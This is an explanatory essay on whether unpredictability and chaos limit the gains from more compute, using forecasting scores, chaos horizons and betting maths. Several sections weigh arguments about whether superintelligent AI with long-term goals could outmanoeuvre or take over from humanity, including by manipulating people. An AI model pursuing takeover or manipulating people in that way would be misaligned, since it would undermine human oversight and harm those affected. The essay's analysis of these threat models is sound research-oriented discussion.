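# Does an unpredictable world limit what more computing power can buy? Prediction, diminishing returns and recursive self-improvement

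## The question and how prediction quality is measured

Some future events are far easier to forecast than others. Fred Espenak's *Total Solar Eclipse of 2037 Jul 13* gives the moment of greatest eclipse to a tenth of a second, more than ten years ahead. Forecasts of next month's weather are only slightly more accurate than the long-run average for the date. The candidates in an election ten years away may not have entered politics yet, and a forecaster can offer little beyond how often each party has won in the past.

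Even the eclipse's time of day can't be predicted exactly, because it depends on the Earth's rotation, which is slightly irregular. Espenak's tenth of a second refers to a perfectly even time scale. For the time of day, the error formula that EclipseWise publishes gives a standard error of about nine seconds in 2037, ten minutes in 2500 and half an hour in 3000.

A recurring argument about artificial intelligence (AI) starts from differences like these. Where the world is unpredictable, extra thinking cannot help much. So ever more capable systems, running on ever more compute (the number of elementary operations spent on training a system or on producing one answer), would gain less and less. The argument contains three claims:

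- The ceiling claim: for many questions there is a level of accuracy that no amount of compute can exceed.
- The shrinking-gains claim: on the way to that ceiling, each further equal increase in effort buys a smaller improvement.
- The slowdown claim: these limits would hold back recursive self-improvement.

In recursive self-improvement, AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do the next round of research. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy counts improvement as recursive only if the system also "gets better at getting better".

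One of these claims can be true without the others. Forecasts of a fair die have a ceiling on their accuracy, but anyone who knows the die is fair reaches it at once. In chess, every position is a win, a loss or a draw under perfect play, so a perfect prediction exists, but each further move of lookahead multiplies the work. Forecasts of weather and elections could have both a ceiling and shrinking gains without slowing AI research, because AI researchers largely need to predict the results of experiments that they can run.

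### Scoring a forecast

Judging whether a forecast is near a ceiling requires a numerical measure of its quality. The most common is the Brier score, which originated at the US Weather Bureau. *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) proposed it for forecasts such as "30% chance of rain". The score is the mean squared difference between the stated probabilities and the outcomes, where an outcome counts as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A perfect record scores 0, always being certain of the wrong outcome scores 1, and always answering 50% scores 0.25.

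Suppose an event has a true chance p and the forecaster states q. With probability p the event happens and the penalty is (1 − q)². With probability 1 − p it fails to happen and the penalty is q². The expected score is therefore

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p − 2pq + q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

where the last step adds and subtracts p². The term p(1 − p) does not contain q, so nothing the forecaster says can change it. The term (q − p)² is the penalty for getting the chance wrong, and it vanishes only when q equals p. Stating one's honest probability is thus the best policy, a property that Gneiting and Raftery (2004), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call strict propriety.

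If p = 0.7, an uninformed forecast of 0.5 has an expected score of 0.25. A better forecast of 0.6 has an expected score of 0.22, and a perfect forecast of 0.7 still has one of 0.21. The largest possible improvement over the uninformed forecast is therefore 0.04, and moving from 0.5 to 0.6 achieves 0.03 of it. Overconfidence is worse than ignorance here, since a forecast of 0.95 has an expected score of about 0.27. Moving from 0.6 to 0.7 is an equal step in probability but improves the score by only 0.01, partly because the score squares the error. A claim of diminishing returns therefore means little without specifying the scales used to measure effort and gain.

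Nobody observes p for a single event, but a long record of forecasts allows a similar split. Kolassa's *The Brier score and its decomposition* works through 64 forecasts, of which 30 came true. Forecasting the overall frequency, 47%, every time would have scored 0.249, while the actual forecasts scored 0.199. Telling likelier cases from less likely ones improved the score by 0.061, and probabilities that did not match the observed frequencies worsened it by 0.012. Correcting every mismatch would lower the score only to about 0.188, and lowering it further would require a better way of telling the cases apart.

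Weather forecasters usually convert such results to a skill score, where 0 means no better than climatology (the long-run average for the place and date), 1 means perfect, and a negative number means worse than climatology. Forecasts three and four weeks ahead score poorly on this scale. *Advancing Subseasonal Forecasting with Machine Learning* (Guan, Mouatadid and colleagues, 2026) examined the physics-based model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), which many regard as the best in the world. After the centre's routine corrections, the model scored 0.07 to 0.10 for temperature at that range. ECMWF also runs a real-time contest for these forecasts, and *The AI Weather Quest* (Talib, Loegel and colleagues, 2026) reports that 42 teams took part in the first six months. Five models beat climatology at both lead times in the first season, and seven did in the second.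 The winning entry, from Guan and colleagues' group, scored 0.06 to 0.07 for precipitation in the first season.

### The floor depends on what the forecaster knows

The value of p(1 − p) depends on the information available, because p is the chance of the event given that information and changes when the information improves. It is therefore useful to define irreducible error as the error that the best possible forecaster would still make with a stated body of information.

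In Brier's original example, it rained on three of ten days. Forecasting 30% every day would have scored 0.21, the best possible score for a constant forecast and so for someone who knew only how often it rained. The actual forecasts, which varied from day to day, scored about 0.095. Someone with that morning's weather charts could evidently do better than 0.21, although ten days are too few to test this well. (Brier's own figures are 0.42 and 0.19, because his version of the score counted rain and no-rain separately, which doubled everything.)

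We can also calculate how far a clue lowers the floor. Suppose a new clue sorts events like the earlier one, with a 70% chance, into two equally common groups, one with a 90% chance and one with a 50% chance. The groups' floors are 0.09 and 0.25, which average 0.17, down from 0.21. This reduction of 0.04 is the variance of the two chances around 0.7. In general, a clue lowers the floor by the variance of the chances it produces, so one that leaves every case at 70% doesn't lower it at all, however much effort went into finding it.

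Yan and Rahal (2024) argue in *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction* that statements about predictability are "entirely conditional on information sets", and that nobody can know how close current methods are to the true limit. Predictability also depends on the exact question. Whether somebody will have a child is easier to predict than when, and a person's vote at the next election is easier to predict than their vote three elections later.

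They are surely right about track records. If a forecaster scores 0.15, the floor is no higher than 0.15, but we can't tell how much lower it might be. For example, meteorologists have long called weeks three and four of the weather forecast a "predictability desert". Guan and colleagues trained a light statistical correction on past forecasts and past weather, and it raised the ECMWF model's temperature skill in those weeks by a further 26 to 37%, so part of the difficulty came from bias in the model. Still, "unknowable" seems too strong in general. Researchers can establish a lower bound on the error with a mathematical proof, or with an experiment in which they control the starting conditions and know exactly what information the forecaster has.

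### Missing facts, unaffordable calculations and indeterminacy

A forecast can fail because nobody has measured the relevant facts, such as the air temperature over an unmonitored stretch of ocean or a voter's private decision to switch parties. Thinking harder about the existing data will not supply these facts.

Prediction can also fail because the calculation takes too much computing power. One example is a pseudorandom generator, a program that stretches a short secret number, the seed, into a long string of digits that looks like coin tosses. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) uses it to argue that randomness depends on how much computing power the observer has. Anyone who holds the seed can compute every digit and score 0. An observer without the seed can do almost no better than 0.25 on the next binary digit, unless they have an unrealistic amount of computing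 power. Yet a long enough stretch of output typically determines the seed, so the observer already has the information needed to work it out. They could find the seed by trying every possibility, but each extra binary digit in the seed doubles the number to try. Nobody has proved that secure generators exist, though much of cryptography relies on them. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) makes the converse point that computation can "create usable information", for instance by decrypting a message that someone already holds.

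A forecast can also fail because nothing determines the outcome in advance. On the standard interpretation of quantum mechanics, physics gives only a probability for when a particular radioactive atom will decay, and there is no further fact to measure or compute.

More computing power directly helps only with calculations that need more computation than is available. A capable system might also reduce the missing facts indirectly, by designing a cheaper sensor or working out which measurement is most worth making, but it would then have to wait for somebody to build the sensor and for the data to arrive. Even this indirect approach can't reduce indeterminacy.

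Real errors are hard to attribute to just one of these causes. *DEUP* (2021), a paper on estimating the uncertainty of machine-learning models, groups errors from too little training data with errors from too little computation in training, since both leave a model short of the best performance its design allows. In weather forecasting, the causes also interact. Small mistakes about the starting state grow exponentially, so a tiny gap in the measurements can ruin a long forecast even if the computation is perfect.

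### What more compute buys

Even where more compute helps, returns can follow different patterns. The table shows three, using invented Brier scores that all start at 0.25.

| Compute, as a multiple of the start | Logarithmic | Power law falling to a floor of 0.21 | Beyond a fixed horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| 100 | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| 1,000 | 0.22 | 0.215 | 0.25 |

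On the logarithmic curve, every tenfold increase in compute brings the same gain, here 0.01. Returns still diminish per operation, because the first 0.01 takes 9 extra units of compute and the next takes 90. A logarithmic curve can't continue indefinitely when the score is bounded. This one would reach a perfect score after 25 tenfold increases and then go negative, which is impossible, so it must flatten at some point.

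The power law has the form E = F + kC^(−a), where E is the error, C is the compute, F is the floor, and k and a are positive constants. In the table, each tenfold increase in compute halves the distance to the floor, so the gains shrink on either scale, from 0.02 to 0.01 to 0.005. If F is zero, the error itself keeps halving and there is no ceiling short of perfection. Distinguishing a floor of 0.21 from one of 0.20 requires data close to the floor, where each further gain takes the most compute. Several curves will often fit the data about equally well if theData span only two or three powers of ten in compute.

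The last column covers the prediction horizon, the lead time beyond which a forecast is no better than a simple baseline such as the long-run average. In the strict version, more compute improves forecasts inside the horizon but not beyond it. In *Predictability of Complex Systems*, Xu, Bi and colleagues (2025) apply a related measure, the time for which forecasts stay above a required accuracy. They argue that if farmers need 80% accuracy and forecasts deliver it for only ten days, heavy spending on monthly forecasts would be worthless to farming.

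That rule is too simple, partly because a slightly better forecast can matter when the stakes are high. In November 2025 the contest entry from Guan and colleagues' group forecast, four weeks ahead, a mid-December cold outbreak in the eastern United States that the corrected ECMWF model missed. One success is weak evidence of skill, but such a warning is useful even at an accuracy well below 80%.

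The observed horizon also depends on the method and the target. *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* (2026) reports that AI models built for ordinary weather forecasting often do worse than climatology after about ten days. *AIFS-SUBS* (2026) describes ECMWF's machine-learning model for longer ranges. In a five-year test, its forecasts of the cloud component of the Madden–Julian oscillation, a slow-moving pattern of tropical cloud and rain, stayed useful for 33 days, against 25 for the physics-based model. Overall, the two models have similar skill two to six weeks ahead, and the machine-learning model uses about 200 times less energy per forecast once trained. A curve of accuracy against compute therefore describes only one method. A better method doesn't raise the ceiling, but it can follow a different curve, so a flattening curve is poor evidence of where the ceiling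 is.

The slowdown claim depends on both the shape of the curve and how fast compute grows. If compute rises tenfold every few years, a logarithmic curve gives steady progress. According to a blog post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP), if a system's rate of improvement instead rises only with the logarithm of its own intelligence, its intelligence after a time T grows like T log T, barely faster than a straight line.

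## The argument that unpredictability blunts intelligence, and the main replies

A company's strategy may take ten years to succeed or fail, and forecasts that far ahead are usually poor. In *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over* (2022), the computer scientists Barak and Edelman argue from this that superior information processing helps less and less as plans reach further into the future.

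They were responding to the fear that AI systems with long-term goals of their own would outmanoeuvre humanity. They accept that AI will surpass people at software engineering, hacking, marketing and parts of science. For the sake of argument, they also accept that somebody will build AI systems that plan years ahead. But they doubt that such systems would achieve much more than people using AI tools could.

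Barak and Edelman's main example compares an AI engineer with an AI chief executive (CEO). Others can test an engineer's bridge design before anyone builds it, but nobody can judge a CEO's strategy with confidence until it has run its course. Barak and Edelman imagine a firm with a human CEO, AI engineers and AI advisers competing against an all-AI firm. They expect AI engineers to be far better than unaided human ones, but an AI CEO to have a modest advantage at most.

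To do much better than a human, the AI CEO would have to find strategies that people could neither find nor check. The equivalent in chess is an engine's queen sacrifice that may be justified only by a huge tree of moves and countermoves. That tree is reliable because the rules of chess are fixed and both players see the whole board. In business, every branch depends on guesses about customers, regulators and competitors, and the guesses get worse at each step.

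### Skill against horizon

Barak and Edelman illustrate the argument with a cartoon graph that has the time horizon along the bottom. Inherent uncertainty rises with the horizon. The skill needed to forecast about as well as possible also rises at first, but it drops once even the best forecaster can't beat a simple rule. For example, looking out of the window is a good way to forecast the next hour's weather, while the best forecast for five days ahead takes a supercomputer and observations from all over the planet. For a date next year, a table of past averages is about as good as anything, and it takes little skill to use.

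They find the same pattern in the advice of Philip Tetlock, a psychologist known for running forecasting tournaments. Tetlock tells aspiring superforecasters (people whose tournament records are among the best) to skip questions that a rule of thumb can nearly settle and those on which elaborate statistical methods do no better than chance. Effort helps most on questions in the "Goldilocks zone" between them.

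The drop in the skill curve is doubtful, however. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023), from a research group that studies the future of AI, points out that good heuristics for an unpredictable system are hard to find. On this view, the best possible performance can still require a lot of skill even as adding more intelligence helps less. Forecasts three and four weeks ahead fit this description, since even one of the world's best physical models is only slightly more accurate than the long-run average at that range.

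AI Impacts also suggests that the horizon should reflect how chaotic or complex the system is, as well as the length of time. Astronomers can predict an eclipse decades ahead, but a pinball player can't plan beyond a few bounces.

The essay makes a separate argument about training. Suppose an AI system takes a long series of actions and learns only from the final result, and each action has a 1% chance of leading to a dead end. It gets through 100 actions about 37% of the time, but through 1,000 actions only about once in 23,000 attempts, so it would almost never have a success to learn from. This is a serious obstacle without feedback along the way. But most long projects provide some, such as monthly sales figures or whether a program runs or crashes, and trainers can reward those intermediate results.

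### What the Swedish data can show

Barak and Edelman's evidence about people comes from Sweden, where about 90% of the men in the cohorts studied took a cognitive test for military service. *Who Becomes a Politician?* (Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues, 2017) linked the scores of men born from 1951 to 1980 to their later occupations. The standard deviations below are Barak and Edelman's conversions.

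| Occupation | Mean score (1 to 9) | Standard deviations above the mean | Annual earnings (thousand kronor) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CEOs, 10–24 employees | 5.8 | 0.4 | 675 |
| CEOs, 25–249 employees | 6.2 | 0.6 | 1,046 |
| CEOs, 250 or more employees | 6.7 | 0.85 | 1,926 |
| Members of parliament | 6.4 | 0.7 | 802 |
| Lawyers and judges | 6.8 | 0.9 | 568 |
| Economists | 7.0 | 1.0 | 530 |
| Medical doctors | 7.4 | 1.2 | 640 |

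Barak and Edelman infer that cognitive skill matters less in jobs with longer horizons. If fast information processing were the key to leadership, they argue, leaders would come from the top 0.1% of scores, about three standard deviations above the mean. Barak and Edelman find it implausible that companies are hiring the wrong people, because companies pay their CEOs enough to attract those top scorers.

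The test has limitations. Most of the men took it at 18, decades before they ran anything. The top score of 9 covers the best 4%, so the test can't separate a very able man from an extraordinary one. This ceiling can't explain the result, because a group drawn entirely from the top 0.1% would average 9, and the large-company CEOs averaged 6.7. The conversions may also be slightly low, since Dal Bó and colleagues put members of parliament 0.84 standard deviations above the average man, compared with 0.7 in the table.

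A bigger difficulty is deciding which jobs have long horizons, which Barak and Edelman did by their own judgement. A commenter on the essay objected that scientists may work on one programme for decades, while many executives think mainly about the next quarter. The table also shows CEOs' scores rising with company size, which goes against Barak and Edelman's reading, since running a larger company presumably means planning further ahead and for more people.

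Selection on several traits at once could produce the same averages even if cognitive ability mattered a great deal. Suppose companies choose CEOs from the top 0.1% of men on an overall measure of suitability, which follows a bell curve and has a correlation of 0.25 with cognitive ability. These men would average about 3.4 standard deviations above the mean in suitability, but only 0.25 × 3.4 = 0.85 in cognitive ability. That matches the figure for large companies, even though greater cognitive ability makes a man more suitable at every level of ability in this example.

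There is good evidence that other traits count. The Swedish army also had psychologists interview the men who scored 5 or more and rate their leadership potential. CEOs and senior politicians did better on this rating than academic economists. Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer (2018), in *Are CEOs Born Leaders?*, combined cognitive ability, noncognitive ability and height, and found that the median large-company CEO was in the top 5% on the combined measure. The median CEO was in the top 17% for cognitive ability alone, according to Business Insider's *An uncomfortable view on what really makes a CEO successful*. CEO pay rose with these traits in a nearly straight line, which gives no sign of diminishing returns within the human range, although the correlations were fairly weak.

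American CEOs may be a more select group. Wai and Rindermann, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *How smart are CEOs anyway?* (2015), found that 37.5 to 41% of Fortune 500 CEOs had attended an elite school and so were probably in the top 1% for cognitive ability. Elite schools also favour wealth and connections, so attendance is only a rough measure of ability.

The Swedish data suggest that running a company doesn't require exceptional cognitive ability, and that other traits matter at least as much among humans. But they provide little evidence about minds beyond the human range. Building a more capable AI system could raise cognitive ability far above any human level while leaving other traits unchanged, and the data on Swedish conscripts include no comparable case.

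Barak and Edelman offer a theoretical reason not to expect a sudden jump beyond the human range. Once a computing system passes a certain threshold, it becomes universal, meaning it can in principle carry out any computation another system can. They think humans passed a similar threshold, and that society's combined resources have mattered more than individual brains ever since. But universal systems can differ greatly in speed. A person with enough pencils and paper could work through tomorrow's weather forecast by hand, but would finish too late for it to be useful.

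In the discussion below the essay, Edelman agreed that the CEO comparison might be its weakest point. He added that even if smarter CEOs would do better, a human CEO with short-term AI tools might gain the same benefit.

### Ceilings on particular abilities

Barak and Edelman use "chaotic" loosely, but Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, use it strictly, for systems that follow fixed rules but in which small errors in estimating the starting state grow exponentially. They challenge the assumption that there is "ample headroom" above humans, meaning that a superintelligence could vastly outperform people at almost everything.

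Headroom can be small for two reasons. A task such as tic-tac-toe may be so easy that people already do it almost perfectly. Or a task may be so hard that nobody can do it well, however intelligent. Heninger and Johnson look for the hard kind. They define a superintelligence as something that has unlimited thinking power, memory and compute but still has to obey the laws of physics. Any limit on its abilities therefore applies to every weaker system.

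In 1814 the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intelligence that knew every force and the position of every particle, and could see the future as clearly as the past. Heninger and Johnson reply that in a chaotic system, approximate knowledge of the present doesn't give even approximate knowledge of the distant future. Instruments have finite precision, and quantum physics makes some uncertainty about atoms unavoidable. Chaos can magnify that uncertainty until it affects things we can see. More precise measurement lets us predict further ahead, but the returns are logarithmic, so each equal extension of the forecast requires multiplying the precision by the same factor.

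This is a good argument for the ceiling claim when it is limited to exact forecasts of systems that researchers have shown to be chaotic. But Heninger and Johnson go too far when they conclude that any such system "offers diminishing returns to intelligence". As they acknowledge, people can often predict a chaotic system's long-run statistics, and a superintelligence might do so better. In some systems, however, the statistics themselves drift unpredictably or depend on how the system started.

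Heninger and Johnson also apply the argument to people. Individual neurons and small networks of neurons can behave chaotically. If that chaos affects what people do, a superintelligence would sometimes be unable to predict how a person would respond to a message, and so would find it harder to manipulate them. They think it likely that some important aspects of human behaviour are unpredictable for this reason, but they say the question of how chaos affects the brain as a whole is partly unsolved.

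### Why unpredictability did not stop humans

The argument that unpredictability blunts intelligence seems to prove too much, because it applies to humans too. If chaos is common, plans need predictions and chaotic systems can't be predicted, then planning shouldn't achieve much for anyone. Yet intelligence has served humans well in the same unpredictable world, where they have eradicated smallpox and landed on the moon. An observer who had met only chimpanzees could have used the same reasoning to conclude that a cleverer ape would gain little.

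One answer is that humans have already found most of the regularities worth finding, and that what remains is close to noise. This could be true, but it needs its own evidence. It also fits badly with the great scientific progress that Barak and Edelman themselves expect from AI.

Their better answer is that human success came mainly from culture. They estimate that the scientific revolution led to roughly a 10,000-fold increase in economic output and a trillion-fold increase in the distances we can measure, though our brains are much the same as those of hunter-gatherers. Newton had far more earlier work to build on than Archimedes did. On this view, individual intelligence has not been the bottleneck since language developed.

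That is plausible as history, but it makes unpredictability look like a weaker constraint. Accumulating knowledge and coordinating many thinkers continued to produce gains over an enormous range. An AI developer could add to both by running many copies of a system that share what they learn. The objection therefore defeats the general claim that extra thinking gains little in a chaotic world. The narrower claim that returns have flattened in certain fields survives, but its defenders have to establish it for each field.

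### The room that remains below the ceiling

A forecaster doesn't need to be omniscient to be far better than humans. Suppose the best possible forecaster would have a Brier score of 0.15 on some set of questions. Human experts would have almost no room to improve if they scored 0.16, but plenty if they scored 0.22. We can't tell which situation we are in from a proof that no one can reach a perfect score of 0.

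People can also easily mistake the limits of current methods for permanent ones. Heninger and Johnson wrote that weather simulations become useless after about ten days, doing worse than historical averages. But the contest forecasts from Guan and colleagues narrowly beat those averages three and four weeks ahead.

More intelligence can also mean answering more questions at the same accuracy, even if unpredictability limits how accurate each answer can be. A system that forecast no better than a capable analyst, but ran a hundred times faster and in a million copies, could study questions that no organisation has the staff to consider.

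Heninger and Johnson agree that many tasks have ample headroom. They argue that nobody should assume this of every task, and that the low ceilings might be in the fields that matter most for power, such as politics and markets. AI Impacts takes a middle position, concluding that Barak and Edelman's argument makes the likely gap in skill smaller than one might expect but doesn't show that it is close to zero. It thinks humans with narrow AI tools are unlikely to be able to compete effectively with a superintelligence.

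### Plans that avoid the unpredictable part

A planner can choose which predictions to depend on. Someone who wants a comfortable office can install heating and air conditioning without forecasting next January's weather. A fraudster who sends a million emails needs to know roughly how many people will reply, but not which ones. Even in pinball, a good player can keep the ball away from the most chaotic parts of the table.

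Feedback can also replace foresight. If a plan has ten steps that each work 90% of the time, and the planner must decide every step in advance, the whole plan works about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). If the planner can notice each failure and retry that step once, with the same chance of success, each step works 99% of the time and the whole plan about 90%. To reach 90% without retries, the planner would have to raise the reliability of every step from 90% to about 99% through better prediction alone.

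*The Structure of Opacity* (2025) similarly argues that a superintelligence could not answer every question, but could still look for actions that work across many possible futures.

Barak and Edelman can accept much of this. A human, perhaps with AI advisers, can follow and check a plan made of short steps with visible results. In their view, a good business decision should improve something measurable, such as market share, even if it lowers profit for a while. If robust plans are best, the AI CEO loses its supposed advantage in strategies that nobody else understands.

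How much it loses depends on how hard robust plans are to find. Checking that a vaccine works is much easier than inventing one, and an AI system could be better at inventing even if people can check the result. Human CEOs could still use that system as an adviser, provided it is as good at advising as it would be at running the company. They would be at a disadvantage if events moved too fast for them to review each step.

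Feedback and retries help only if someone notices the failure, the damage is reversible and there is time for another attempt. A country usually can't repeat a war it has lost. *The Structure of Opacity* notes that medical researchers often have to run a trial to find out what a drug does to the whole body, and that they can't make the body respond faster. Planners who rely on feedback instead of accurate prediction may therefore be limited by how quickly results arrive.

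### Contests with a lot of luck

In a contest, both sides face the same limit on prediction, so a competitor only has to be better than its opponent. A trader who is always five seconds ahead of a rival doesn't need to know next year's share prices. *Limits of the Technological Singularity* (2020), an earlier paper, argues that superintelligence might be only slightly better than humans at prediction, but it grants this point and notes that an accountant who finds 3% more in tax savings will get the job.

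Unpredictability still reduces the value of greater skill. Suppose each side's result is its skill plus luck, and the luck follows a bell curve. If the standard deviation of each side's luck equals the gap in skill, the better side wins 76% of the time. If the standard deviation is five times the gap, it wins only 56% of the time. A low ceiling on skill can also narrow the gap, because it leaves the stronger side little room to be better.

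Barak and Edelman would add that the AI system faces a human with AI tools, so the gap between them is smaller than a comparison with unaided humans suggests. This reply is strong if the tools are about as capable as the AI system and people can trust them, but it fails if the tools are much weaker or share the system's goals.

The more rounds a contest has, the more likely the better side is to win it. If rounds are independent, someone with a 55% chance of winning each one wins a majority of 11 rounds 63% of the time, and a majority of 1,001 rounds 99.9% of the time.

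### How small edges compound

In chess, a small advantage per decision can add up. For *Limits of the Technological Singularity*, researchers had the chess engine Stockfish play itself 100 times, stopped each game after 20 moves and had the engine choose the next move using larger and larger searches. Beyond about half a million board positions, doubling the search changed the chosen move only about 5% of the time. The paper presents this as diminishing returns, but it also estimates that a player who finds a better move 5% of the time, and never a worse one, would win 60 to 70% of games. Over 40 moves, such a player has an 87% chance of finding at least one better move.

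The effect is larger when winnings can be reinvested. Take a bettor who wins 55% of even-odds bets and stakes a fraction f of current capital each time. A win multiplies the capital by 1 + f and a loss multiplies it by 1 − f. Since logarithms turn multiplication into addition, the average growth per bet in log terms is

g(f) = 0.55 ln(1 + f) + 0.45 ln(1 − f)

This is highest where 0.55/(1 + f) = 0.45/(1 − f), which gives f = 0.10. With a 10% stake, g is 0.55 × 0.0953 − 0.45 × 0.1054, or about 0.005, which means growth of about half a percent per bet. Over 1,000 bets the logs add up to about 5, and e⁵ is roughly 150, so the typical bettor ends up with about 150 times the starting capital despite losing 450 of the bets.

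Luck still matters a lot, since about 6% of such bettors would be behind after 1,000 bets. Overconfidence can also remove the whole gain. A bettor who believes the chance of winning is 60% when it is really 55% will stake 20% of their capital on each bet, and that capital will shrink slightly over time.

The same mathematics supports the sceptics. If the bettor wins with probability 0.5 + e, the best possible growth per bet is about 2e², so halving the edge cuts growth to a quarter. After 1,000 bets, a bettor who wins 52.5% of the time typically has 3.5 times the starting money, compared with 1.2 times at 51%. Where unpredictability makes the edge very small, a large gain takes a huge number of bets.

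Many important decisions are rarely repeated. After ten bets at 55%, the typical gain is 5% and about half of bettors are behind. A CEO may make only a handful of major strategic choices, and a government may face one decisive crisis in a generation. An AI system that ran thousands of companies would make more of these decisions, but the results would not be independent if every company relied on the same interest-rate forecast.

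Markets are also limited in size. A bettor who starts with $10 million stakes $1 million on the first bet. After a 150-fold gain, the stake is $150 million. Few people would accept a bet that large at even odds, and trying to place it would move the price. The bettor's edge disappears once the price implies a 55% chance.

Opponents also learn. A 55% winning record takes about 400 bets to reach two standard deviations above chance, and by then the typical bettor has multiplied the starting capital by seven. After that, rivals may copy the strategy or refuse to play. AI Impacts suggests treating markets as "anti-inductive", because people look for patterns and their responses make the patterns disappear. A capable system could keep searching for new advantages, but each would last only for a limited time.

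### Evidence that could settle the disagreement

The two sides disagree mainly about quantities. The most direct test would be to give stronger and weaker AI systems the same forecasting questions, at lead times from days to years, and measure the gap between their scores. Barak and Edelman's argument implies that the gap should close as lead times lengthen, and that it should close at shorter lead times in fields such as business strategy. If stronger systems kept a clear lead several years ahead, the argument would be much weaker. Forecasting tournaments already provide some evidence of this kind.

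Forecasting scores alone can't show whether a planner can work around what it can't predict, so researchers also need to measure how well its plans turn out. Barak and Edelman call for experiments on how noise and unpredictability affect reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards. Researchers could train models of different sizes in the same simulated economy, then increase the randomness and see how much of the larger models' advantage remains. The result would support Barak and Edelman if the advantage disappeared even when the models could revise their plans along the way, and would favor their critics if it survived.

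A trial of the two imagined firms would come closer to testing the real question, provided the human CEO's AI tools were as capable as the systems that run the all-AI firm. If the all-AI firm won 55% of the time, it would take about 400 contests to distinguish its advantage from luck, so a few famous successes or failures would prove very little.

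## Chaos: what each gain in precision buys

For a chaotic system, we can calculate how much further ahead a more precise measurement lets us predict. In the simplest systems, each tenfold gain in precision adds the same amount of time to the forecast. In a turbulent fluid such as the atmosphere, each gain probably adds less time than the one before, and there may be a fixed limit to how far ahead we can predict.

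### The horizon of a simple chaotic system

Suppose a forecaster knows a chaotic system's rules exactly but makes a small error δ in measuring its starting state. After a time t, the error has typically grown to about

δ × e^(λt)

where λ is the Lyapunov exponent, the average exponential rate at which small errors grow. The forecast stays useful until the error reaches Δ, the largest error the forecaster can tolerate. Setting δ × e^(λT) equal to Δ and solving for T gives the horizon:

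T = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ)

The error doubles every 0.69/λ units of time, so halving the starting error adds one doubling time to the forecast, however good the forecast already was. Boffetta, Cencini and colleagues note in *Predictability* that the forecast time T depends mainly on λ, because the logarithm makes T insensitive to the starting error δ and the tolerated error Δ. The formula strictly holds only while the error is much smaller than the system's range of motion.

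These are the logarithmic returns described earlier. If errors double every three days, for example, each tenfold gain in precision adds ten days to the forecast.

The horizon also varies with the starting state, since λ is only an average. *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples* (Palmer, 2024) illustrates this with meteorologist Edward Lorenz's 1963 three-equation model of chaos. Small errors barely grow for a while from some starting states, but from others, two nearly identical states soon end up in different halves of the model's range. Weather services look for the same difference by running an ensemble, typically about 50 forecasts from slightly different starting conditions, and measuring how quickly they spread apart.

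### Twelve bounces of a pinball

Heninger (2023) calculates the prediction horizon for a simplified game of pinball. A ball bounces without friction between three round posts, each with a radius R of 2 cm and a gap L of at least 5 cm to its neighbours. Two possible paths for the ball approach a post in parallel, a tiny distance d apart.

A path that would pass a distance b from the post's centre hits the post at an angle θ from the centre line, where b = R sin θ. If two paths differ by d in b, they differ in θ by d/(R cos θ), which is at least d/R. The bounce turns each path by 2θ, so the two paths leave the post at an angle of at least 2d/R to each other. By the time they reach the next post, their separation is at least

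L × 2d/R = (2L/R) × d = 5d

Each bounce therefore multiplies the error by at least five, so λ is at least ln 5, or 1.6 per bounce. If the starting error is the width of an atom, about 10⁻¹⁰ metres, 12 bounces multiply it by at least 5¹², or 244 million, to 2.4 cm. That is more than the radius of a post, so the forecaster can't tell whether the ball will hit the next one.

Better measurement helps very little. Someone who knows the starting position to a micrometre can predict about six bounces. Measuring it 1,000 times more precisely, to a nanometre, adds only about four more, because ln 1,000 / ln 5 = 4.3.

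Heninger treats the width of an atom as roughly the limit that quantum mechanics sets on precision, and concludes that no intelligence could predict more than 12 bounces. That limit seems too strict for something as heavy as a pinball. By a rough calculation, the uncertainty principle would allow a position error as small as about 10⁻¹⁷ metres for an 80-gram ball moving at a metre per second. Vibrating atoms in the ball and the posts would limit the precision well before that, but even if they didn't, an error ten million times smaller than an atom would allow prediction of only about 22 bounces.

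To follow the ball through 1,000 bounces, a program needs arithmetic with about 700 digits. An ordinary laptop can handle that, but the result would be worthless because nobody can measure the starting position to 700 digits. In the terms used earlier, the forecast fails for lack of facts, which a faster computer can't supply.

### Errors that climb from small eddies to large ones

Errors in predicting the pinball grow at a single typical rate, but errors in predicting the atmosphere grow at many. According to Palmer, Lorenz noted in a 1972 talk that errors in the position and strength of cyclones double about every three days. Errors in individual clouds double faster, and errors in the small eddies inside the clouds double faster still.

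If errors doubled every three days at every scale, measuring the atmosphere 1,000 times more precisely would add 30 days to the forecast. But more precise measurements leave errors mainly in the smaller eddies, where they grow fastest, so the gain is smaller. Lorenz argued in *The predictability of a flow which possesses many scales of motion* (1969) that in some fluids the forecast horizon "cannot be lengthened by reducing the amplitude of the initial error". With the values he chose, the limit was about an hour for motions the size of a cumulus cloud, a few days for ordinary weather systems and a few weeks for the largest patterns.

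A short calculation shows how a limit can arise. Physicists describe eddies by their wavenumber k, which is large for small eddies, and write E(k) for the flow's energy per unit of wavenumber. An eddy has a size of about 1/k and a speed of about the square root of kE(k). Dividing size by speed gives the time it takes to turn over:

τ(k) = k^(−3/2) E(k)^(−1/2)

Durran, Weyn and Gingrich (2017), in *Upscale and Downscale Error Growth*, take this as the time an error needs to spread from eddies of one size to eddies twice as large. If the energy follows a power law, E(k) ∝ k^(−p), then τ is proportional to k^((p−3)/2). Halving the size of the eddies doubles k, which multiplies τ by

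r = 2^((p−3)/2)

Suppose a forecaster removes all errors from the largest eddies, then from eddies half that size, and so on. The forecast lasts until the remaining error spreads back up through each size to the largest eddies, which takes a total time proportional to 1 + r + r² + r³ and so on. When p is less than 3, r is less than 1, so even infinitely many terms add up to a finite sum, 1/(1 − r).

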